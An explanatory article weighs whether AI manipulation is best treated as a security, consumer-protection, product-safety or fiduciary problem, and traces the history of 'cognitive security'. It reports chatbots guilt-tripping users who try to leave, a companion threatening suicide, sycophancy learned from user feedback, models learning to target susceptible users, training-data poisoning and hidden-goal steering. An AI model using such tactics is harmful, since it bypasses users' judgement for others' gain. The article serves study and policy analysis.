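# AI manipulation as a security problem or a consumer protection problem

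## What counts as AI manipulation, and four ways to treat it

AI manipulation occurs when an artificial intelligence system influences a person by bypassing or weakening their reasoning rather than by giving them reasons and evidence. The systems at issue are mostly chatbots, which use a large language model to generate replies to what a user types. People consult them about money, health, politics and love, and some of the companies that run them earn more the longer a conversation lasts.

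Researchers and officials disagree about what kind of problem AI manipulation is. Some treat it as a security threat, with attackers and defences. Others treat it as a matter of consumer protection, product safety, or the loyalty an adviser owes a client. The choice of framing settles who should act, what they must show and what they can do.

### An example and a definition

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,200 adults chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot (one offered as a friend, partner or confidant) built for the study. Each participant then sent a farewell, such as "I'm going to head off now". Some got a plain goodbye, while others got the reply "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Participants could end the conversation with an on-screen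 button, but those who got the plea stayed for 42 seconds on average, compared with 16 for those who got the plain goodbye. The plea came from the researchers' audit of six commercial companion apps. Five of the apps used tactics of this sort, in response to 37.4% of farewells on average.

The plea offers no good reason to stay, since a program does not exist for one person and has no needs. When it works, it seems to work through irritation and the habit of not walking out on someone who is upset. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample that the researchers coded by hand, just over half of the people who wrote back did so politely.

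If Jessie had instead written that the user had set out to rehearse for a job interview and had one question left, that would have been rational persuasion. The user could check the claim, weigh it against dinner and still leave. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses or impairs that scrutiny.

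Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues count it as a special case of manipulation, and Jessie's plea involves some deception. But another reply in the same experiment kept people from leaving for over a minute and a half on average, just by saying there was one more thing to tell them. That reply need not contain any falsehood because it works by withholding something, so a rule against false statements probably wouldn't cover it.

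Coercion takes options away, by force or by a threat too grave to refuse. One of Jessie's replies described grabbing the user by the arm, which is the language of coercion, but the button still worked. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), an interview study of 16 young adults who had romances with chatbots, includes a case that is harder to classify. One woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. From a human partner, this would be close to coercion. She was frightened even though she knew she was not dealing with a person. The threat belongs with manipulation because the program could do nothing to her and the threat's force came entirely from her fear.

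Nudging changes the setting in which people choose but leaves their options open, such as by making the "stay" button bigger than the "leave" button. Researchers call a design a dark pattern when it steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. De Freitas and colleagues describe the farewell tactics as a conversational dark pattern, so the line between nudging and manipulation is not clear.

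Scholars also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) reports that many accounts include covertness, but that at least one philosopher has offered counterexamples. Jessie's plea would make a fair counterexample, because anyone could see that it was meant to keep them there. A commercial version would leave out the company's interest in longer sessions. If the law defined manipulation as covert, a company could argue that its chatbot's plea didn't qualify because it was made openly.

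Intent raises a similar difficulty, because Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing a person's reason, and it is unclear what deliberation means in a program. A definition based on how the influence works avoids both problems, but it departs from some older usage. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that the word can mean tricking a patient into consent in medicine and tricking voters in politics, and finds that deception or trickery is common to the various definitions.

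Manipulation is still hard to separate from legitimate persuasion in a transcript, because real conversations often mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs when something bypasses a person's judgement, whatever the consequences. Outcome harm occurs if the person ends up poorer, sicker or otherwise worse off as a result.

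Process harm and outcome harm can easily occur separately. A participant who read Jessie's plea and left at once suffered process harm at most. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees was also harmed financially. Her chatbot boyfriend would block her in anger during arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more. Outcome harm can also occur without manipulation, as when good arguments for a healthier diet lead someone into an eating disorder.

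Legislators can base a rule on either. Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act as prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This excludes trivial cases, but it requires someone to show the harm and what caused it. Krook doubts that the Act will do much about chatbots that worsen a person's mental state over months, through conversations that each look insignificant.

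People who test a model before its release have no users to study yet, and research ethics forbid them from inflicting real harm on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues therefore use stand-ins. They count the manipulative cues in a model's replies to estimate process harm, and measure small changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour to estimate outcome harm.

El-Sayed and colleagues argued for focusing on the process of manipulation rather than its outcomes. They reasoned that outcomes depend heavily on the person, since advice to count calories helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight, whereas hardly anyone defends manipulation itself. They also expected that tackling the process would remove the root cause of many bad outcomes. This last argument looks weaker now, because Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict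 how far a model changed people's minds. A regulator who polices the process may have to justify the policy on the ground that people are entitled not to have their judgement bypassed, whatever the outcome.

### What sets a chatbot's behaviour

The provider is the company that develops or supplies the AI system. A deployer is a business that builds a provider's model into its own service and instructs the model, such as a shop that creates an AI sales assistant. The user is the person typing. One company can be both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

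Most of a chatbot's behaviour comes from training, which the provider controls. Engineers first train the model on a large amount of text, then adjust it towards replies that people rate highly. The ratings come from paid reviewers and from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so this adjustment can lead to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

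This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model led ChatGPT to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, none of which the company had intended (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, highlighted OpenAI's list of changes that had each looked like an improvement by itself but had probably contributed to the problem: an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and fresher data.

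Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already produced a more extreme version in simulation. They took a small model with ordinary safety training, had it talk to simulated users, adjusted it towards the replies those users approved of, and repeated the cycle. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible to such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their backgrounds and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers had written gullibility or dependence into those backgrounds, so susceptible people are harder to identify in real life. But the experiment shows that targeted manipulation can arise without anyone designing it, and a spot check on typical users could easily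 miss it.

After training, the deployer adds instructions, usually in a text that the model receives before the conversation and the user never sees. A model may manipulate users even if these instructions don't ask it to. Smith and colleagues cite work in which models told only to be persuasive resorted to flattery, emotional appeals and false authority. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments with 2,012 participants in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products, and most of the shoppers did not notice. On some companion services, members of the public write the characters. One of them created the character that threatened suicide, modelling it on a mentally ill figure from a book that the woman did not know.

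Memory is the remaining influence. Many services store facts about a user and feed them back to the model in later conversations. Suppose a man mentions in March that he distrusts his doctor, and in June asks whether to take the tablets she has prescribed. If the service retrieves the March remark, the answer may lean towards his suspicion when the question called for medical evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for this kind of failure, in which a stored belief or preference distorts a later, different task. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored profiles to more agreement with the user in some models but found no increase in at least one, possibly because that model was bad at compiling profiles.

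### Four framings

People who treat AI manipulation as a security problem aim to protect perception, reasoning and judgement from hostile or hazardous influence, on the model of computer security. They call this cognitive security. According to *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (2026), the idea appears mostly in military contexts, where the danger is an adversary. Armed forces, security agencies and companies' security staff are responsible for the defence.

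Consumer protection guards people's money and their ability to make informed choices in a market against businesses that mislead them or treat them unfairly. Public enforcers act on consumers' behalf. In the United States, these are mainly the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general.

The product safety approach aims to protect the user's life and health from badly designed products and missing warnings. Injured people or their families sue the company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that they generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate, which is hard when the harm comes from a system whose workings nobody can trace.

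The loyalty framing starts from the trust people place in an adviser. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) compares chatbots with doctors and lawyers, who have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the benefit of the people who rely on them. Chatbots currently owe users no such duty, and Erickson would place it on the companies that design and deploy them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) assigns it to whoever controls the relevant settings, such as the system's memory or how hard it works to keep users engaged.

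The same facts can fit several framings. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to build users' trust and then abused that trust. This sounds like a complaint about disloyalty, but the states brought it under consumer protection law, as AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports. OpenAI responded in terms of product safety, pointing to its parental controls and age-specific protections. Complaints about Character.AI have also been framed in two ways. A family brought a wrongful-death suit in 2024, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says several states then opened investigations that identified potential consumer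 protection and privacy violations.

### Comparing them

Anyone choosing between the framings needs to put the same questions to each:

1. Who takes responsibility?
2. Which threats does it cover, and which does it miss?
3. Which remedies does it give?

Suppose a commercial app had sent Jessie's plea. A security team would look for an attacker, but might find none if the plea came from training on whatever kept users talking. A consumer agency doesn't need an attacker, because it can pursue the company that profits. It can ask a court to impose financial penalties and order safeguards, as the eight states are doing with OpenAI, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). But it would have to fit a needy goodbye into a legal category such as misleading or unfair conduct.

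A user who sued over the app's design would struggle to show an injury. Half a minute is a small loss, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that the law of civil wrongs offers fewer remedies for purely emotional harm. On Lange's account, the company could breach a duty of loyalty without harming the user, by putting its interest in longer sessions ahead of the user's interests. But a court would first have to accept that the company owed that duty.

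If a foreign intelligence service ran the same app to befriend soldiers, the consumer agency could not reach the defendant, so a lawsuit over the design would be almost pointless. The security team would now have an attacker to defend against, and could block the app and warn the soldiers without waiting for anyone to prove an injury.

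## Where the idea of cognitive security came from

Cognitive security began as a worry that enemies could deceive computers. In *The Mesh and the Net*, Libicki (1994) sorted possible attacks on a society that depended on computer networks into three levels. A physical attack damages wires, switches or databases. A syntactic attack disables the computers' operating logic, as a virus can. A semantic attack leaves the computers running normally but feeds them false statements, which they process as true.

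### From deceiving machines to deceiving people

Libicki imagined a bank that lets a program make its lending decisions. Many applicants ask for their loans to be sent to the People's Bank of the Third World, which is not on the list of registered banks. The program adjusts its rules to win business, so it starts to allow this. The applicants turn out to be fake, and the People's Bank is a front for arms dealers. Libicki suspected that semantic attacks might be the most dangerous of the three kinds of attack, though observers at the time thought them the least. Computers miss the small signs that would make a human banker suspicious, and a network spreads a mistake quickly.

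The victim in this example is software. Libicki also expected forged videos of political leaders, but discussed them separately, as a reason people would come to trust only their own circle.

A group at Dartmouth College shifted attention from attacks on software to attacks on people. George Cybenko led its Semantic Hacking Project, which *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches* (Thompson and Guillory, 2025) dates to 2001–2003. Thompson was a member of the project, so the history is partly a participant's account. The group's paper *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) describes "cognitive attacks" as attacks that succeed only if they change what users perceive and then what users do.

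Computer security had no category for attacks that work by deceiving users. A standard account from 1981 listed three threats: disclosing information without authority, changing it, and withholding it. Someone who posts a lie on an open message board does none of these. Cybenko and colleagues therefore broadened the definition of the system to include its user, and counted the system as damaged if the user received false information. Under this definition, fraud and propaganda were security breaches even when nobody had broken into anything. The group admitted that this made it hard to separate advertising from cognitive hacking.

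They also saw a gap between ordinary computer security, which tries to keep intruders out before anyone posts misinformation, and the law, which applies after someone has acted on it. They wanted tools for the time in between.

To show how an attack works, they borrowed a model of betting from information theory. Two horses race repeatedly. The first wins with probability p and pays o₁ dollars for each dollar bet, while the second pays o₂. A gambler who puts a share b of the available money on the first horse and the rest on the second can expect wealth to grow at the average rate

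W = p log(b·o₁) + (1 − p) log((1 − b)·o₂).

The best choice is b = p, which means betting on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. Suppose two horses are evenly matched and each pays $2 for every $1 bet. The gambler bets half on each, gets the stake back every time and has no reason to play. If a hacker spreads a false report that the first horse pays $3, the gambler would expect the money to grow by about 22% a race, and that could persuade them to play. A lie about the horses' chances could also change how they split the money.

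The gambler in this model reasons perfectly from false figures, but Jessie, the companion chatbot that begged people not to leave, gave them hardly any figures to reason from. The Dartmouth group's defences mostly check whether information is true or where it comes from, so they suit the gambler's problem much better than the one Jessie's users faced.

Some of the defences were for a reader with only one source. Software could verify the source's identity and score its record for accuracy. It could also model how the information normally develops and flag sudden departures, such as a weather reading far outside the pattern of previous years. Cybenko and colleagues saw that an attacker could get round this by leading the reader away from the truth in small, believable steps, as a good mystery novel does.

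They also considered a puzzle posed by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Finding a number between one and a million takes 20 yes-or-no questions if the answers are honest. If the person answering may lie up to k times, the questioner can ask each question 2k + 1 times and accept the majority answer, which takes 60 questions when one lie is allowed. The group doubted that this would help with the cases they had collected, since people reading a message board don't repeatedly question those who post on it. They thought the method would suit a longer exchange between a user and an information service.

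Other defences compared several sources. Users could rate the sources, and software could combine the ratings. Software could also look for messages that agreed suspiciously well, or for similarities of style that revealed one author using many names. The group also drew on the Byzantine generals problem, in which plotters must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors who tell different people different things. According to Thompson and Guillory, the project was mainly conceptual and produced a working prototype of only one countermeasure.

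### A founding case that was also investor fraud

Cybenko and colleagues begin their list of seventeen examples with NEI Webworld, a Dallas printing company in bankruptcy liquidation that had no business or assets. In November 1999, three men in their twenties bought up its shares for $0.05 to $0.17 each. They then used computers in a library at the University of California, Los Angeles, to post over 500 messages on investors' message boards, announcing that a wireless company was about to take over NEI. In some of the messages, they pretended to be other investors.

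The shares closed at 13 cents on a Friday. On Monday they opened at $8 and passed $15 within an hour. The men sold everything, making about $364,000, and by 10:14 a.m. the price was down to 25 cents.

A month after the sale, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, announced a civil suit against the three men in *Arash Aziz-Golshani, Hootan Melamed & Allen Derzakharian* (1999). A court froze their assets and ordered them to stop. The suit relied on Section 17(a) of the 1933 Securities Act, Section 10(b) of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act, and Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under Section 10(b). These federal antifraud provisions forbid deceiving people in connection with the sale or purchase of securities.

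Federal prosecutors in California brought criminal charges against two of the men. The SEC's *Arash Aziz-Golshani et al. and Arash Molayem* (2001) reports that one pleaded guilty to securities fraud and conspiracy and received 15 months in prison, while the other pleaded guilty to conspiracy alone and received 10 months. By the time the civil case ended two years later, the court had ordered the defendants to pay about $1 million, according to the SEC's *Arash Aziz-Golshani et al* (2003), partly because one of them had manipulated eleven other stocks in the same way. That defendant also owed $566,433 in restitution from the criminal case.

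A founding case of cognitive security was fairly routine investor fraud. The authorities could win it with a false statement, a link to the sale of shares, and the names of the people responsible, without the idea of a cognitive attack. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Charged in Web Scheme to Boost Price of Tiny Stock* reported that the jump in the share price alerted regulators, who traced the messages to the library, where security cameras helped identify the men.

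The advantage of a security approach would have been speed, since investors who bought on Monday morning lost their money weeks before the SEC went to court. Thompson and Guillory argue that three of the Dartmouth countermeasures might have exposed the fraud, but two of these look doubtful. A program that flagged the sudden rise in price would have raised the alarm only on Monday, when the shares had already opened at $8. Analysis of writing style might have shown that a few people had written hundreds of posts, but Cybenko and colleagues had themselves warned that it does not work on short messages. The third countermeasure, user ratings, could have made readers warier of new accounts over the weekend.

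Like NEI Webworld, another example on the list involved a regulator. A man registered misspellings of popular web addresses, and people who made those typing mistakes landed on his sites, where advertisements kept opening when they tried to leave. The Federal Trade Commission went to court to shut the sites down. The companion apps' farewell messages were also meant to keep people from leaving, but by working on their feelings rather than their browsers.

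Cybenko himself looked to investor protection. In *Cybenko web full of false info* (2002), an article in the college newspaper The Dartmouth, he pointed to a bill in Congress that would make companies' disclosures more accurate.

But fraud is easier to prosecute than political influence. Cybenko and colleagues explained that the US Constitution does not protect lies told to defraud people, but the government may not punish false ideas and must tolerate some factual error in public debate. If the three men had posted 500 messages urging people to stay at home on election day, the SEC would have had no case. The next people to take up cognitive security were worried about political influence.

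### Crowds and foreign adversaries

Rand Waltzman, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on Russian influence campaigns in April 2017. Thompson and Guillory credit his testimony with popularising the term "cognitive security" among national security specialists.

The transcript, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Cyber-Enabled Information Operations* (2019), contains an example of what Waltzman called a cognitive denial of service. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a server so many empty messages that it stops working. In Waltzman's example, from December 2011, opponents of the Russian government used a Twitter hashtag to share instructions for a planned demonstration. Government supporters flooded the hashtag with ten junk messages a second, so people could no longer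 find the instructions, even though Twitter itself kept working. Twitter did not intervene because the messages broke none of its rules.

This attack did not depend on anyone believing anything false, so it goes beyond the Dartmouth group's focus on misinformation. The attackers and the targets were both Russian, so there was no foreign adversary either. Waltzman's written statement does not include this example. It focuses on Russian operations against the United States and its allies, and calls for a coordinated national defence involving government, the armed forces, industry, the media and citizens' groups.

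Waltzman distinguished cognitive security in three ways from social engineering, which computer security specialists already knew about. Social engineering means tricking people into giving access to a system, for example by phoning an employee and asking for a password. It targets a few individuals, whereas cognitive security deals with the exploitation of biases in large groups. Changing people's minds is also the goal of an influence campaign, rather than a means of breaking into a computer. Finally, Waltzman wanted cognitive security to rely on formal models and measurement, while discussions of social engineering were mostly qualitative.

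Waltzman asked for a centre of excellence to do this work. It would be a nonprofit outside government that brought together experts in fields from psychology and computer science to marketing and political campaigning. It would set research goals, develop techniques with the people who would use them, and provide training. In the oral testimony, Waltzman said the centre would not run operations, though the written plan included a response team to identify influence campaigns and send out warnings.

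The centre was to serve government, industry, universities, think tanks and public interest groups, and to defend people "both as individuals and collectively". Waltzman wanted the US government to pay for its first five years, but acknowledged that this could make the centre look like an arm of the state. He suggested foundations and international organisations as alternative funders.

This plan did not address consumers separately and gave no consumer agency a role. But Waltzman mentioned in passing that the design of an interface can influence users without their noticing, which a consumer lawyer might call a dark pattern.

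The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) took up a more military version of the idea. *Cognitive Warfare*, a report from the alliance's chief scientist, traces the work to 2020, when an innovation unit began to study cognitive warfare and suggested adding a "human domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. NATO has not recognised cognition as a separate domain, but in June 2021 France hosted the alliance's first scientific meeting on cognitive warfare, and that autumn NATO ran a competition for ways to protect its forces from cognitive attacks. In 2022 it made cognitive warfare a research priority, and over 200 experts have since worked on it.

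NATO defines cognitive warfare as the fight for "cognitive superiority", in which each side uses military and other means to gain an advantage in how people understand events and make decisions. This covers attack as well as defence, and the chief scientist mentions both in the report's foreword, although the report describes NATO's own research studies as purely defensive. Anyone who applies this vocabulary to consumer chatbots is borrowing it from people who may want to use the techniques themselves.

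The work took years to become a formal concept, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024) describes that concept as still in development. Krewson, its architect, explains the reasoning behind it in a personal capacity in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (2025). Cognitive warfare targets both human and machine cognition, so it again includes cases like Libicki's gullible loan program. It can also target one person at a time. Krewson imagines an attacker who reads someone's smartwatch data and sends a message when stress or tiredness has weakened that person's judgement.

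Krewson also writes that technology companies deliberately make their platforms addictive, and that people's dependence on them is a "strategic vulnerability" that adversaries can exploit. The companies matter to Krewson chiefly because they create this vulnerability, whereas a consumer agency would probably start with the companies themselves, since they chose the design and profit from it. Krewson lists regulation among the defences but finds such measures fragmented and slow.

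### The move to chatbots

In 2003, Cybenko and colleagues at Dartmouth wrote that people would probably believe a humanlike software agent on a website more readily than they would believe a person, and that no conscience would stop the agent from saying whatever its programmers wanted. They suggested that the law might need new doctrines because such techniques seemed to bypass critical thinking.

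When Thompson and Guillory returned to the project in 2025, they connected it with generative AI, which they treated mostly as a way to mass-produce persuasive text, fake images and false consensus. In *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, Yin and Heng extend the idea to the relationships people form with chatbots. Their examples include military programmes, hospital patients with "AI psychosis" and young adults who think AI could replace romantic partners. Yin and Heng direct the Cognitive Security Task Force at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had a programme of talks and publications for spring 2026.

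Yin and Heng define cognitive security as protection against "unauthorized access to and hazardous influence over cognitive processes", such as perception, reasoning, learning and judgement. A lie about a takeover changes what an investor believes, but the investor can still weigh evidence. Yin and Heng are more worried about influence on these processes than about false beliefs, partly because people whose judgement has suffered may be unable to notice the damage. Their concern is therefore close to the definition of AI manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens reasoning.

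Other researchers had written about similar problems under the names cognitive liberty, cognitive safety and mental privacy. Yin and Heng considered these terms but chose "security" because they thought it best covered technologies that people build with malicious intent, adapt for hazardous influence or use for misaligned goals. They also liked its association with computer security, where engineers keep looking for weaknesses and repairing them, and they wanted to suggest the security of living among people who care what happens to you.

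The argument about malice only partly supports "security" over "safety". Security specialists are used to dealing with malicious people, but a chatbot can become manipulative without anyone intending it, and product safety routinely deals with unintended hazards. The argument about repair is stronger because companies keep changing their chatbots after release, so a single inspection beforehand isn't enough. One OpenAI update, for example, made ChatGPT sycophantic.

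The task force's most concrete proposal is an inventory of features in cognitive technologies that someone could abuse. The inventory is modeled on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each known software flaw an identifier so that everyone dealing with a flaw can refer to the same thing. Yin and Heng want developers to find and fix the features before release, when doing so is cheaper. Information operations already have a comparable catalogue of tactics, DISARM.

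The scheme of attacker, target, weakness and defence still fits cases where an outsider uses AI against people. Yin and Heng describe an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich, who ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for four months. The accounts posed as real people and posted over 1,000 comments, inventing life stories to match what the AI had inferred about the users it was answering. The comments scored far higher for persuasion than those of nearly all human members, and nobody identified them as AI. The researchers were the attackers, the forum's members were the targets, and the weakness was their trust in personal experience. Reddit could have defended the members by detecting the accounts.

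A companion app that pleads with its user fits less well. The user chose the app, so there may be no "unauthorized access", and the case depends on whether the influence is hazardous. The attacker might be the app's maker, or there might be no attacker if the plea emerged from training. Jessie's plea could go into the inventory, but a list of flaws leads to repairs only if the people who make the product want to repair it. A company usually wants to fix software that leaks passwords, but one that earns more from longer conversations may regard the plea as a useful feature. The entry would then help a regulator more than the company's engineers.

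Many of the older defences also weaken when a chatbot talks to one person in private. Verifying the source doesn't help, because the app is genuine. User ratings can make the problem worse by rewarding flattery, as they probably did at OpenAI. Repeating a question, as in Ulam's puzzle, might expose an occasional lie, but a model that has learned to flatter may give the same answer every time.

Influence by chatbots is also harder for outsiders to detect. Investigators of the NEI Webworld fraud could read the messages on public boards and watch the share price. Waltzman's proposals likewise assumed that analysts could study influence on large groups in social media data. A chatbot may influence millions of people, but each of them sees only their own private conversation. The company that runs the service is usually best placed to compare the conversations and find a pattern, but its own conduct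 may be in question.

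## Working out who is manipulating whom

The transcript of a manipulative conversation often doesn't show who is behind the manipulation. For example, a woman might complain to a regulator that a chatbot talked her into spending $400 on a sleep supplement by recommending the same brand whenever she mentioned being tired and playing down the alternatives. The seller may have filled the web with fake reviews that the chatbot picked up. The chatbot's maker may be earning a commission. A pharmacy may have built the chatbot on another company's model and told it to push the brand. It's also possible that nobody planned anything, and the model learned in training that people like a confident recommendation.

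A threat model helps to work out who is manipulating whom by setting out who might do harm, by what route, with what aim and against whom. The method comes from computer security, and *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) found that most versions made for AI still deal almost entirely with security. The paper extends LINDDUN, an established method for finding privacy threats in software, to generative AI. It also criticises earlier surveys of privacy attacks for not identifying who is responsible, who is at risk and who benefits. Asking who benefits is also useful when studying manipulation, because a company can profit from a fault it never planned.

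### An outsider uses a model on other people

A government, a political campaign or a fraudster can use a model to message people who never knowingly open a chatbot. The victims think they are dealing with a person, as members of the Reddit forum did when researchers' AI accounts argued with them. The supplement seller could do the same with an account that poses as a fellow insomniac.

Models may already be good at running influence campaigns. Anthropic tested a version of its Mythos 5.1 model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and had it run a simulated campaign. The model's score fell within the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seemed too easy to measure the strongest models.

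The text of a message is weak evidence of who sent it. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) describes a propaganda detector that scored 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, and uses such detectors to look for loaded language, appeals to fear and flag-waving in propaganda that models wrote on request. But the detector was trained on whole articles, and a two-sentence forum comment gives it much less text to analyse. Investigators will probably learn more from the accounts, such as when they were created and whether their posts are coordinated. The model's provider may also have a record of who requested the text.

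### An outsider corrupts a system that people trust

An outsider can also manipulate people through a chatbot they already use, by planting material that may enter its training data or appear on web pages it looks up while answering. The provider is then a victim along with its users, but it is also the party best able to fix the system.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that one Russian network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network apparently aimed mainly to flood the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers. The paper cites a 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses.

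An audit of this kind shows that a chatbot repeats falsehoods, but not where it got them. The chatbot may have learned a false story in training or found it in a web search while answering. Investigators can ask the same question again with web search turned off. If the story disappears, it probably came from the search results, and the provider can block the sites without retraining the model.

Researchers disagree about how easily propaganda gets into models through training. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how much models agreed with political and other narratives when told that different authors had written them. The paper says its results might mean that models trained on enough varied text can resist planted narratives, but that this is hard to verify because developers disclose so little about their training data.

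The TildeOpen developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training data instead of relying on the model to resist it. They believed nobody had done this before. Blocking known propaganda sites would not have been enough. Russian restrictions also suppress ordinary writing that contradicts the official line, so the remaining text is lopsided even if none of it was planted.

Providers have made more progress against planted instructions, which tell the model to do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of such attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23%, which means failures fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. But a fake review of a sleep supplement makes a false claim rather than giving an instruction, so the model has to judge whether to believe it.

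Planted material tends to leave traces. A chatbot may cite the planted pages, the pages may repeat each other, and chatbots from rival companies may make the same false claim. If only one company's chatbot makes the claim, that company's own choices become a more likely explanation.

### The provider designs for engagement or sales

Sometimes the manipulator is the company that makes the chatbot, and the victims are its customers. The company usually wants longer sessions or more sales, and it controls the chatbot's training, interface and memory. Erickson gives the example of someone who asks a platform funded by payday lenders for advice on small-business loans. Krook worries about therapy chatbots, where the user may be looking for emotional support while the system works to maximise a company's profits.

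The aim can also be political. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that a developer can choose training data that favours a particular opinion. One of its examples is the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refuses to talk about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

Some manipulation is visible in chat transcripts. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists dark patterns such as asking too many follow-up questions and raising intimate subjects unprompted. But it also says a chatbot may favour a brand because of either a commercial arrangement or biased training data. An investigator needs the company's records to tell which. Useful records would be contracts with advertisers, staff targets for session length, and results of experiments in which the company compared two versions of the chatbot and kept the one people used for longer.

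### A deployer gives the model hidden instructions

A shop or pharmacy that builds on another company's model can manipulate its customers with a few lines of text the customers never see. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) describes a hypothetical cooking assistant that mentions a sponsor's brand of appliance without disclosing the sponsorship.

*CogManip* (2026) tests what models do in this position. The model has a goal the user cannot see, and it writes private thoughts as well as replies. In one tactic on the test's list, the model pretends to be neutral when it has already settled on an answer, and leaves out the alternatives. In another, it gives way briefly so that the user relaxes, then steers back towards its goal. The pharmacy's chatbot could use either tactic on the woman who cannot sleep.

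The provider bears some responsibility here, because its training affects which instructions the model follows. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful instructions from deployers than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, although it did better on most measures of alignment.

The best evidence is the deployer's instructions to the model, which a regulator can demand. Anyone else can ask the same model the same questions outside the deployer's service. If the model doesn't praise the supplement there, that suggests the deployer is responsible for the praise.

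### Nobody intends it: the GPT-4o update

A model can also learn to manipulate in training without anyone intending it. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is an unusually well documented example, because the company published an account of its mistakes.

OpenAI scores a model's replies in training with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. How much weight each signal gets matters as much as which signals are used. OpenAI believes that adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with the update's other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

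OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but their approval offers little reassurance when the fault is flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could stop a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", and this fault did not involve one.

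Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report of an exchange from the period in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

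OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let personality and behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. Willison compared OpenAI's account to the report engineers write after an outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug".

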